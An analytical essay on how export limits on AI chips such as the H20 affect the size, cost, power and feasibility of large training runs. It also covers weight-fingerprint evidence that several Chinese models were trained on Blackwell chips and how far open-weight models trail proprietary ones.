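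Training methods improve while a run is under way, which limits how long a run should last. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three each year. Suppose a programme wants the best possible model by a fixed date and cannot change its methods once the run starts. If the run lasts T years, its result is proportional to T × 3⁻ᵀ. This peaks at T = 1 ÷ ln 3 years, or about 11 months, and a longer run would produce a worse model.

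The best length is shorter for a developer whose cluster is also growing, because waiting gets it more chips as well as better methods. Worldwide additions of AI computing capacity have grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. If a developer's cluster grows at that rate, the best length is 1 ÷ ln 7.5 years, or about six months. A programme with a fixed stock of H20s has reason to train for nearly twice as long as its better-supplied competitors. An 11-month run of 10²⁶ FLOP at 30 per cent MFU would need about 78,000 H20s instead of 261,000.

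The calculation is a simplification. Developers can change some methods during a run, and a company that sells its models may not be able to wait 11 months for a new one.

### Failures put a ceiling on cluster size

The most useful published failure rate comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). During 54 days of pretraining on 16,384 H100s, Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions, about 78 per cent of them due to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. That is one interruption for every 50,700 chip-hours, or one every three hours across the cluster. The cluster still spent more than 90 per cent of the time on useful training.

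If each interruption stops the whole cluster for time R, including the time to repeat lost work, then:

share of time running = 1 ÷ (1 + chips × R ÷ 50,700 chip-hours)

The table's figures for the runs above are based on Meta's interruption rate and an assumed loss of 15 minutes per interruption, which is consistent with Meta's 90 per cent figure.

| Run | Chips | Time between interruptions | Share of time running |
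|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 on H800s | 2,048 | 25 hours | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V3 on H20s | 13,700 | 3.7 hours | 94% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s | 29,300 | 1.7 hours | 87% |
| 10²⁶ FLOP on H20s | 195,500 | 16 minutes | 51% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on H100s | 146,000 | 21 minutes | 58% |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP on H20s | 978,000 | 3 minutes | 17% |

For DeepSeek-V3, switching to H20s would add about three days of downtime. For the larger runs, buying more chips to compensate for downtime causes more downtime. As the cluster grows, its output approaches that of 50,700 ÷ R chips that never fail. With R at a quarter of an hour, the ceiling is about 203,000 chips, regardless of their speed. This limits an H100 cluster to the output of about 203,000 H100s and an H20 cluster to that of only about 30,000 H100s.

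Recovery time therefore matters much more to a programme with slow chips. Finishing the 10²⁶ run in 100 calendar days would take 5.5 million H20s if recovering from each interruption took 15 minutes, but 288,000 if it took five. Keeping spare servers ready and saving the model's state more often both shorten R. These figures assume that every failure stops every chip, but a programme can also let the other copies of the model continue while it repairs one.

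Clusters of this size exist. In June 2025, xAI's Colossus had 230,000 chips, of which 200,000 were H100s and H200s, according to IFP. This shows that an operator can house and run that many chips, but not that xAI used them all in one training run. Nobody has published a failure rate for a large H20 cluster. The H20 draws less power than the H100 and may fail less often, but many interruptions come from cables, switches and software, which H20 clusters also use.

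### More network tiers and bigger batches

A larger cluster also needs more tiers of network switches. AI clusters typically use a fat tree, in which the lowest tier of switches connects to the chips and each higher tier connects the switches below it. With 64-port switches, two tiers can connect 2,048 chips at full speed and three tiers can connect 65,536. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s fit in two tiers. A cluster of 13,700 H20s would ordinarily need three, and one of 195,500 would need four or a different design.

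Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek estimate that the network costs about $4,400 per chip with two tiers and $7,500 with three. They describe a way to avoid the third tier by connecting each of a server's eight chips to a separate two-tier network. This design can connect 16,384 chips at the two-tier price, which is enough for the DeepSeek-V3 run on H20s.

The batch size is harder to work around. If each copy of the model runs on a pipeline of 128 chips (16 stages, each split across eight chips), 29,300 H100s form about 229 pipelines. A batch of 63 million tokens, the size DeepSeek-V3 used, gives each pipeline 67 sequences, and on a conventional schedule the chips sit idle for 18 per cent of the step. The 195,500 H20s form 1,527 pipelines with only ten sequences each and sit idle for 60 per cent. Cutting that to 18 per cent with the same layout would take a batch of about 420 million tokens.

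In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), McCandlish, Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, derived a rule for the extra data that bigger batches use:

tokens needed = minimum tokens × (1 + batch ÷ critical batch)

The critical batch is the batch size at which training takes twice the minimum number of tokens. Doubling a batch well below that size nearly halves the number of steps and adds few tokens, whereas doubling one well above it nearly doubles the tokens needed and hardly reduces the steps. If the critical batch for a 10²⁶ run were 420 million tokens, raising the batch from 63 million to 420 million tokens would increase the arithmetic by 74 per cent. If it were a billion, the increase would be 34 per cent.

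Critical batch size differs between models and rises during training, and no developer has published a figure for it for a run this large. Better pipeline schedules would also reduce the idle time. Even so, a programme that needs 6.7 times as many chips has to find 6.7 times as much work to do in parallel, and beyond some point its only option is to train for longer on fewer chips.

### What the cluster costs

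IFP compares whole clusters instead of chips. It starts with a cluster of B300s training in FP8 and, using Epoch AI data on 41 clusters, divides the amortised cost into 71 per cent for servers, 19 per cent for the network between them and 10 per cent for energy. It then scales each cost to estimate that of a cluster built from another chip with the same total arithmetic. Server cost scales with the number of servers and their price, which IFP approximates with cloud rental rates. Network cost scales with the number of chips, and energy cost scales with the servers' maximum power.

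An eight-chip H200 server does 16 quadrillion FP8 operations per second and a B300 server does 36 quadrillion, so a programme needs 2.25 times as many H200 servers for the same computing power. An H200 server rents for $22.58 an hour, compared with $41.24 for a B300 server. The three parts of the estimate are 0.87, 0.43 and 0.15, which add up to 1.45, a penalty of 45 per cent. IFP rounds this to about 50 per cent and calls its figures high-level estimates.

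Applying the method to the H20 requires a server price. The newest well-sourced chip price is the $11,500 that IFP used for 2025. That is 35 per cent of the $33,000 that Malagon and colleagues assume for an H100, the same ratio as the rental prices in the *AReaL-Hex* tests, and 46 per cent of an assumed $25,000 for an H200. The table applies both ratios to IFP's H200 rental rate and uses an assumed 7.8 kilowatts for an H20 server, which is an H200 server's 10.2 kilowatts less the difference in chip ratings.

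| Cost relative to a B300 cluster with equal FP8 arithmetic | B300 | H200 | H20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of servers | 1 | 2.25 | 15.2 |
| Servers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 2.1 to 2.7 |
| Network | 0.19 | 0.43 | 2.9 |
| Energy | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.8 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.45 | 5.7 to 6.4 |

An H20 cluster costs about six times as much as a B300 cluster and four times as much as an H200 cluster. The network costs as much as the servers or more, because every H20 gets the same network equipment as a B300 but calculates at a fifteenth of the speed. A careful buyer would spend less on the network, since an H20 needs only about half of an ordinary InfiniBand connection to hide expert traffic in BF16. Halving the network cost would lower the total to between 4.3 and 4.9 times the cost of a B300 cluster. If the B300 programme did most of its arithmetic in FP4, an H20 cluster with a full network would cost about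 nine or ten times as much as the B300 cluster.

Price is the least certain part of the estimate. With Nvidia's Hopper shipments to China halted, anyone adding to a cluster would have to buy from another owner, perhaps at a very different price. A company that already owns H20s pays only for electricity and staff on a new run, though it gives up the other work those chips could have done.

A large company or a state could afford the 10²⁶ run. At these prices, the chips cost about $2.2 billion as H20s or $1 billion as H100s.

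### Power, and what it gives away

The H20 has a lower power rating than the H100 but does much less arithmetic per watt.

| Chip | Rated power | Watts per trillion BF16 FLOP/s | Relative to the H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 | 1,100 W | 0.49 | 0.7 |
| H100 | 700 W | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| H20 | 400 W | 2.70 | 3.8 |
| RTX 4090D | 425 W | 2.89 | 4.1 |
| RTX PRO 5500 | 600 W | At least 2.0 | At least 2.8 |

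Based on the chips' ratings, the H20 uses nearly four times as much energy as the H100 for the same training at equal MFU. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that performance per watt improves 1.6-fold a year. At that rate, the H20 is nearly three years behind the H100 in energy efficiency.

Including the rest of the server makes the comparison worse for the H20. Processors, fans and network adapters account for about 4.6 of an H200 server's 10.2 kilowatts, and an H20 cluster needs 6.7 times as many of them. Assuming 7.8 kilowatts per H20 server, the power ratio rises to 5.1. Both ratios use maximum power. A chip with most of its arithmetic disabled may draw less than its rating in training, so a meter reading from a working H20 cluster would be better evidence than either ratio.

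Cooling and power conversion add to the load. Malagon and colleagues allow 30 per cent for them, which gives these totals at maximum server power:

| Run | On H100s or H800s | On H20s |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 in 54 days | 3.4 MW | 17 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days | 48 MW | 248 MW |
| 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days | 242 MW | 1,240 MW |

Electricity for the DeepSeek-V3 run on H20s would cost $2 million to $2.5 million at the $88 to $110 per megawatt-hour that Malagon and colleagues use for Mexico and Brazil. That is under 2 per cent of the price of the chips. Finding a site with a large enough grid connection is harder than paying for the electricity.

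Scher and Thiergart consider electricity use a poor way for outsiders to find secret AI data centres. A site with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, as much as some 5,500 American homes, and about 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts. Scher and Thiergart worry that a state could link 20 sites of 5,000 H100s into one large run, and suggest that a government would accept the added cost of splitting it, even if that were, say, 30 per cent.

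Below-threshold chips weaken this argument. Matching 5,000 H100s takes about 33,400 H20s in 4,200 servers, drawing roughly 23 to 33 megawatts. The programme can either run a much more conspicuous site or divide the chips among four or five sites of the original size, each with its own staff and links. If it divides them, a plan for 20 sites becomes one for 80 to 100. It also has to acquire 6.7 times as many chips, which leaves more purchase records and involves more people.

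Even so, Scher and Thiergart think a state could probably arrange hundreds of megawatts covertly. They recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings, which works better the more chips a programme needs. Gaming cards are an exception because many private individuals own them, and monitoring them all would intrude on privacy. Scher and Thiergart still expect whistleblowers or intelligence agencies to notice an attempt to pool large numbers of these cards.

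### Limits per chip and limits on totals

IFP argues that a single chip's performance has limited strategic relevance, because a buyer can network weaker chips to build a cluster as powerful as the buyer wants. This is nearly right for a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's. A programme can replace 2,048 H800s with 13,700 H20s at a price a large company can afford, with modest downtime and a power supply that many existing sites have.

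The argument weakens at 10²⁶ FLOP. The programme would need 13 per cent of the H20s in IFP's count for 100 days, more if MFU fell below 40 per cent, and it would have to solve the problems of restarts and batch size at a scale where few developers have worked. At 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the argument fails because there are too few chips. Every H20 in IFP's count, working on a single run for 100 days at 40 per cent MFU, would perform 7.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, only one and a half times the estimate for Grok 4. Epoch AI finds that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, frontier runs would need more than the entire stock within three months of reaching Grok 4's size.

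A limit on each chip's performance therefore caps total compute only when something else limits the number of chips. In China, both the import bans and the scarcity of domestic chips have limited that number. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Cottier (2026) estimates in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, one of China's largest, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest.

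Some newer rules directly limit total computing power. The threshold in the American rule on remote access equals 758 H100s or about 5,070 H20s. The total compute for a run still depends on how long the chips are used. At 40 per cent MFU, 758 H100s would take a little over four months to match the compute used in DeepSeek-V3's pretraining.

Proposals for international agreements face the same question. Scher and Thiergart ask whether inspectors should monitor every site with more than 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents, and conclude that nobody can yet say. Even the lowest threshold would allow a substantial model, since 1,000 H100-equivalents running for a year at 40 per cent MFU would do 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly four times the DeepSeek-V3 run. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies record GPU-hours for each type of chip and weight them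 into a comparable total. GPU-hours capture long runs that a chip count misses, but the weights still have to reflect each chip's training speed.

McCandlish's disclosure has made any threshold harder to set. backslashN argues that it is bad news for agreements that verify compute, such as Plan A in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040 and AI research becomes public. As backslashN describes the plan, publishing better methods is safe as long as inspectors monitor every cluster large enough to use them. If frontier models take less compute than people assumed, smaller clusters become dangerous sooner. Vladimir_Nesov replies that the largest Claude models may have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, so whether the disclosure is bad news depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require.

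Below-threshold chips delay that moment but don't prevent it. If methods keep improving threefold a year, a cluster of H20s can reach the level of a cluster with the same number of H100s about 21 months later, without any new chips.

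## Checking the estimate against models that were trained

An estimate of training compute is easiest to check against a run whose developer has disclosed which chips it used, how many, and for how long. DeepSeek-V3 is the clearest case. At 35 per cent of the BF16 peak, about 2,030 H800s would need 54 days to perform the run's 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and DeepSeek used 2,048. The agreement is partly circular, since 35 per cent is close to the MFU DeepSeek achieved in this run. Other Chinese developers have disclosed less, so an analyst first has to establish which chips they used.

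### Hunyuan-Large and the H20

Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, released in November 2024, is the main candidate for a large model trained on H20s. It is a mixture-of-experts model with 389 billion parameters, 52 billion of them active, and was trained on about 7 trillion tokens. By the 6-FLOP rule, that is 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. *Whack-a-Chip* (Gupta, Walker and Reddie, 2024) describes it as state of the art on several benchmarks against Llama 3.1, Mixtral-8x22B and DeepSeek-V2. Those are all open-weight models, which anyone can download, so the comparison puts Hunyuan-Large among the best open models of its time but doesn't show that it matched the best proprietary ones.

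The evidence for the H20 is a statement in the README, the file that introduces Tencent's published code. Gupta and colleagues also tested how far the code alone could narrow down the chip. The training script uses NCCL, a communication library that works only on Nvidia GPUs. It also uses the BF16 number format, which rules out chips older than Nvidia's Ampere generation. Finally, it has the GPUs exchange data directly over InfiniBand, a feature that Nvidia reserves for data-centre products. Several chips meet all three requirements, including the A100, H100, H800 and H20, so the code alone is not enough to identify which one Tencent used.

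The identification therefore depends on the README. Developers often publish training scripts so that others can fine-tune a model, and they may test those scripts on different chips from the ones they used for pretraining. Tencent may well have used H20s, but the evidence is much weaker than it is for DeepSeek, which described its use of H800s in detail.

Supply would not have been an obstacle, since the run needs about 5,400 H20s for 90 days at 35 per cent MFU, and SemiAnalysis estimates that Nvidia made a million that year. Gupta and colleagues put the H20 at three-quarters of the H100's performance, which would cut the number needed to about 1,080. Their performance figure is five times the H20's actual share of the H100's BF16 speed, so it makes the export limit look far weaker than it was.

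### Ant's cheaper chips

Ant Group, the financial technology company affiliated with Alibaba, described a model called Ling-Plus in March 2025. The model has 290 billion parameters, 28.8 billion of them active. Ant trained it on 9 trillion tokens, which took about 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and claimed it matched models of similar size. The company used five kinds of accelerator for the training and identified them only by letters and specifications. Bloomberg reported that they included Chinese chips from Alibaba and Huawei.

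Ant estimated that training on 1 trillion tokens would cost 6.35 million yuan on high-performance chips and 5.08 million on lower-specification ones, a saving of 20 per cent. A programme that saves money this way may still need many more chips or much more time.

The saving doesn't carry over to H20s either. At equal MFU, an H20 would have to rent for 12 per cent of an H800's price to make the same training 20 per cent cheaper. In the *AReaL-Hex* tests it rented for about 35 per cent, which would make the training 2.3 times as expensive. Ant's result must therefore come from lower prices, better utilisation on the slower chips or different hardware.

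### Kimi and MiniMax on H800s

Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2, released in July 2025, on H800s. With 32 billion active parameters and 15.5 trillion tokens, the run took about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, slightly less than DeepSeek-V3. Moonshot did not disclose how many chips it used. At 35 per cent MFU, about 1,100 H800s would finish the run in 90 days, so a company with a modest stock of them could have trained the model. Moonshot also named the H800 for Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026.

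MiniMax reported that reinforcement learning for its M1 model, released in June 2025, took three weeks on 512 H800s and cost $534,700 in GPU rental. That is 258,000 GPU-hours at about $2.07 each. The figure leaves out pretraining, so it is a poor guide to the cost of the whole model.

These cases confirm that developers can train strong models on export variants with slower chip-to-chip links. They are a poor test of the H20, because the H800 keeps the H100's full tensor throughput and the H20 does not.

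### Reading the chip from the weights

The most detailed evidence on the newest models comes from *Top Chinese Frontier AI Models Carry the Fingerprint of Export-Controlled NVIDIA Blackwell*, published on 12 November 2026 by Unemployment Labs, a group led by former OpenAI researcher Will DePue. The group examined published weights for traces of the chip used to produce them.

Before training starts, software fills a model with pseudorandom numbers. A starting value called the seed determines the sequence, and the chip divides the job among parallel threads. *What the Blackwell fingerprint in Chinese AI models means* (Owen, 2026) explains that a large job uses 2,048 threads for each streaming multiprocessor. An H100, H200 or H800 has 132 multiprocessors, so it uses 270,336 threads. A B200 or B300 has 148 and uses 303,104, while a GB200 or GB300 has 152 and uses 311,296. The same seed therefore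 puts the same numbers in different places in the model on chips with different thread counts.

Training overwrites most of this pattern. But some weights hardly change, such as those for tokens that never occurred in the training text, and the others stay faintly correlated with their starting values. The researchers searched for the seed and thread count that best reproduced these traces, then tested the match on weights they had kept out of the search.

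The matches are too strong to be chance. Unemployment Labs would expect the best accidental match across some 6 trillion combinations to reach about 8 sigma (standard deviations), but the strongest evidence for each Blackwell model ranges from 49 to 1,385 sigma. The method also gave the right answer for all 24 models whose developers had named their hardware. The researchers also reproduced the patterns of DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 on physical Blackwell chips.

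An AMD MI300X could produce the same thread counts if someone configured it in an unusual way. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the researchers ruled this out by comparing 377 values that Nvidia and AMD chips calculate slightly differently. The published weights matched Nvidia's result for 363 of them and AMD's for none, according to Owen. The test was inconclusive for the other models, though it is unlikely that someone configured a whole cluster of AMD chips this way.

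The larger uncertainty is what happened after initialisation, because a developer could create the starting weights on one machine and train on another. Kimi K2.7-Code, for example, builds on weights that Moonshot initialised on Hopper chips, but a small part of it matches the B200 or B300. A developer would naturally initialise a run of this size on the training cluster, so Blackwell training is the best explanation for the six models, though this remains an inference.

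The table combines these readings with the earlier cases. Qwen3-235B is from Alibaba, and GLM-5 is from the Chinese developer Zhipu. Their FLOP figures come from their active parameter and token counts.

| Model | Released | Chips | Basis for naming the chips | Training FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunyuan-Large | November 2024 | H20 | README, as Gupta and colleagues report it | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 2,048 H800s | Developer | 3.3 × 10²⁴ |
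| Ling-Plus | March 2025 | Five unnamed types | Developer, specifications only | 1.6 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-235B | April 2025 | Not disclosed | None | 4.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | H800s, number not disclosed | Developer | 3.0 × 10²⁴ |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | Not disclosed | None | 6.8 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | April 2026 | B200 or B300 | Fingerprint | About 4 × 10²⁴ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | Fingerprint | About 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
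| MiniMax-M3 | June 2026 | B200 or B300 | Fingerprint | About 3 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | Fingerprint | About 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Ling-3.1-flash | October 2026 | GB200 or GB300 | Fingerprint | About 7 × 10²⁴ |

The figures for the five fingerprinted models are rough. Unemployment Labs estimated how many GPUs each run needed, assuming 35 per cent utilisation and a run of two to three months, or six to eight weeks for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The FLOP figures in the table come from reversing that calculation with the B200's BF16 peak. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro, the best estimate is 2,000 to 2,500 GPUs, but the full range is 750 to 6,000, so the true compute could be about three times higher or lower.

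The sixth Blackwell model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, has the same seed as Kimi K3 and may be the same model with further post-training, so it should not count as a separate pretraining run.

### How "six models" became "every leading model"

Unemployment Labs found Blackwell patterns in models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant. The newest models it could read from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun matched Hopper. It found no Nvidia fingerprint in the weights released by Meituan, which says it trained LongCat-2.0 entirely on specialised AI processors.

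TechCrunch covered the study on 13 November and, according to Owen, wrote that the companies had trained the models on restricted chips, which goes further than the study's finding. *Заборонені чіпи Nvidia стоять за найпотужнішими моделями штучного інтелекту в Китаї* (Сизов, 2026), apparently a Ukrainian translation of the article, does include the caveats that the companies may not have trained the models entirely on Nvidia chips and may not have broken export law.

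A second TechCrunch article followed on 17 November, when Nvidia announced that it had stopped selling H200s to China. Technopolis News, which appears to have rewritten that article, applied the claim to "every leading Chinese AI model" and named Grace Blackwell. ServerNews' *NVIDIA больше не будет продавать Китаю ускорители H200* (2026), which credits TechCrunch, mentions traces in Chinese models but does not say that every model has them.

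The study does not support either detail of the broader version. Leading companies such as Alibaba and Zhipu had readable models that matched Hopper, and two of the six Blackwell models matched the B200 or B300, which are not Grace Blackwell systems. An analyst should cite the original study and list the models by name. The method requires published weights, so it cannot test closed models.

### No confirmed frontier run on H20s or gaming cards

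No developer has documented pretraining a frontier model mainly on H20s. Hunyuan-Large comes closest, but there is little evidence of what hardware it was trained on, and its recorded comparisons are with open models.

The fingerprint results give some evidence against widespread H20 pretraining. The H20 has 78 active multiprocessors, so at 2,048 threads each it would use 159,744 threads, compared with 270,336 for an H100, H200 or H800, which Unemployment Labs says share the Hopper fingerprint. If the newest readable models from Tencent, Alibaba and Zhipu carry that fingerprint, their developers did not initialise them on H20s. They could still have used H20s for training afterwards, including reinforcement learning.

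News reports conflict on whether Chinese companies used H20s to train models abroad. Semafor's *China tech giants move AI training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025) reports that Alibaba and ByteDance were training on H20 servers in Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware's *China's top AI firms shift model training overseas to access Nvidia GPUs* covers the same development but describes access to H100- and A100-class chips. The second account is more plausible because companies could then legally rent unrestricted chips abroad and had little reason to go there for H20s.

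There were enough H20s for runs of this size. Matching the 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells estimated for DeepSeek-V4-Pro would take about 30,000 to 38,000 H20s in BF16, at most 2.6 per cent of IFP's count. Cost helps explain why a company would prefer Blackwell. At $11,500 each, 38,000 H20s would cost $437 million before servers and networking. Unemployment Labs uses about $70,000 per Blackwell GPU, based on the reported cost of a large installation, so 2,500 would cost about $175 million.

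No one has published a frontier pretraining run on gaming cards, with either standard or upgraded memory. The best-documented case of pretraining on gaming cards is still Puro-2B, which has about 2 billion parameters.

### Other sources of compute and capability

A model's release date does not show which export rule its chips had to meet. Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 more than two years after H800 sales to China became illegal, yet named the H800 as the model's hardware. Gupta and colleagues describe stockpiling as a common response to expected restrictions. Developers can therefore keep using H800s bought in 2023 to train new models that seem at first to show that later limits failed.

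Chips abroad are a larger complication. China Money Network's *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips* (2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser, said Moonshot gained access to high-end Nvidia chips in Thailand. It also quotes the investor Stephen Wu as saying that the rules restricted where a chip went, not who used it. The November 2026 rule on remote access now restricts some of this use, but companies had already trained all the models in the table.

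A single overseas site can provide more compute than a large stock of chips inside China. Unemployment Labs cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that about 36,000 Blackwell chips were being installed in Malaysia for ByteDance. In BF16, they would match roughly 547,000 H20s, more than a third of IFP's count. An analyst who looked only at chips inside China would attribute any models trained on those Blackwells to clever use of weaker hardware.

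Smuggling is harder to establish. *The Information* reported in December 2025 that DeepSeek had built its new model with thousands of chips that intermediaries dismantled abroad and brought into China. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of this and that the claim "seems far-fetched", according to China Money Network. A US official later said that DeepSeek had trained on Blackwells, according to ARY News' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban*. The fingerprint supports the official's claim about the type of chip, but it cannot show whether the chips were in China or how DeepSeek got them.

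Developers can also save compute through distillation, which means training a model on answers from another company's stronger model. The same US official said that DeepSeek's model probably relied on distillation. The 6-FLOP rule counts the training on those answers but leaves out the compute used to build the stronger model. Nobody can say how much compute this saved without knowing how much of the training data came from such answers.

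Better model design has a similar effect. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Tencent's Hunyuan-Large matched or beat it on several benchmarks with about a seventeenth of that compute, largely because of its mixture-of-experts design. That saving is larger than the H20's disadvantage in arithmetic speed, and it doesn't depend on which chip is used.

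Shen (2026), in *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?*, reports that a growing number of Chinese laboratories are trying to move earlier training phases onto domestic chips. A company may therefore use Chinese, Hopper and Blackwell chips for different parts of one model's training, and disclosing only one type would not account for the total.

### How far open-weight models trail

Analysts often compare open-weight models with proprietary ones to measure where Chinese developers stand, because the strongest open models are Chinese. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates how long open models took to reach scores that frontier models had already achieved. On 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

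Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks models can complete, measured by the time each task takes a person. It put open models about 4.4 months behind closed models in September. The length of task that closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months, so a 4.4-month lag means they can handle tasks 2^(4.4 ÷ 5.5), or 1.74, times as long as open models can. Mozilla also cites an average gap of four months on Epoch AI's capabilities index.

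The choice of test can change the apparent trend. In June, Dborin's *Prediction* (2026) extended the trend on one popular index and projected that the gap would vanish on 3 December 2026. Across 18 benchmarks, however, the average lag had stayed at just under five months. On the predicted day, the lag was still three months by Raschka's measure.

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, warn against using one set of benchmarks for models from different periods, because each benchmark reflects the concerns of its time. But they think GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that have brought Anthropic much of its revenue. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, is more pessimistic and warns that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind.

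Frontier training compute grows fivefold a year and methods improve threefold, so effective compute grows 15-fold a year, or about twofold in 93 days. A lag of that length therefore corresponds to a twofold gap in effective compute. Some of that gap could come from methods, so the lag doesn't establish that Moonshot had half as much training compute as the leaders.

Direct estimates suggest a much larger difference. Kimi K3's pretraining took about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, while Epoch AI estimates 5 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, about 40 times as much. The ratio would be about eight for a Claude model just under 10²⁶ FLOP. At 15-fold annual growth, ratios of eight and 40 correspond to lags of nine and 16 months. The estimates are uncertain and Kimi's excludes reinforcement learning, but they are hard to reconcile with a simple conversion from days to chips.

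Amazon is a second reason for caution, because it can buy flagship accelerators without export limits, yet its best open model trailed by almost twice as long as Moonshot's. The lag depends on how much a company invests, what it publishes and how much it learns from others. Even Moonshot's 93-day lag cannot be used to measure the effect of below-threshold chips, since Kimi K3.1 Pro has a Blackwell fingerprint.

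### Whether chip limits worked

Gupta and colleagues conclude from Hunyuan-Large that hardware limits are futile because better software makes weak chips useful. DeepSeek-V3 is stronger evidence for this position. Training it took 2.788 million GPU-hours, which would cost about $5.6 million at $2 an hour, and it was among the best open models at release. Nvidia, which has a commercial interest in looser rules, also argues that restrictions on the H20 did not stop China's AI progress (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia says H20 export controls didn't stop China's AI progress*).

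DeepSeek-V3 is difficult to use in this way because its H800s probably trained at most about 10 per cent more slowly than H100s, so the model mostly shows what a company could do with 2,000 flagship-class processors. The $5.6 million cost figure also excludes earlier research and trial runs. In congressional testimony, Gregory Allen found some merit in the claim that the export controls had failed, but rejected the idea that high-performance AI can be built without huge numbers of advanced chips.

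People who defend chip limits argue that efficient methods also help companies with more hardware. Nvidia, for instance, used DeepSeek's communication software in its own H100 test. On this view, DeepSeek's methods reduced everyone's cost of reaching a given level of capability, and the company with the most chips could still train a more capable model.

The move to Blackwell is the best evidence that chips remained scarce. If H20s and good software had been enough, companies would have had less reason to seek flagship accelerators abroad or take legal risks to get them. Saif Khan, a former White House technology official, said that reliance on smuggled Blackwells showed a "massive shortfall" of domestic chips, according to ARY News. McGuire argues in *China's AI Chip Deficit* that Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*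 finds that developers trained over 90 per cent of 130 Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware.

This evidence shows that developers value better chips, but not that total compute decides who leads. In Mozilla's September comparison, closed models held the top four places on a widely used index and open models the next four, as one would expect if compute mattered. But perhaps eight to 40 times as much training compute seems to have put the leaders only a few months ahead on public tests. Part of the explanation may be that followers need fewer resources, because they can use published methods and distil from existing models.

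The record suggests that limits on individual chips did not prevent Chinese companies from training strong models at 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP. The 2022 limit hardly reduced the training speed of the chips it allowed. The 2023 limit reduced it severely, but companies could avoid much of the effect by using older H800s or renting Blackwells. No published training run shows whether a company with only H20s could train a model at 10²⁶ FLOP, so the estimate for that size depends on calculation alone.
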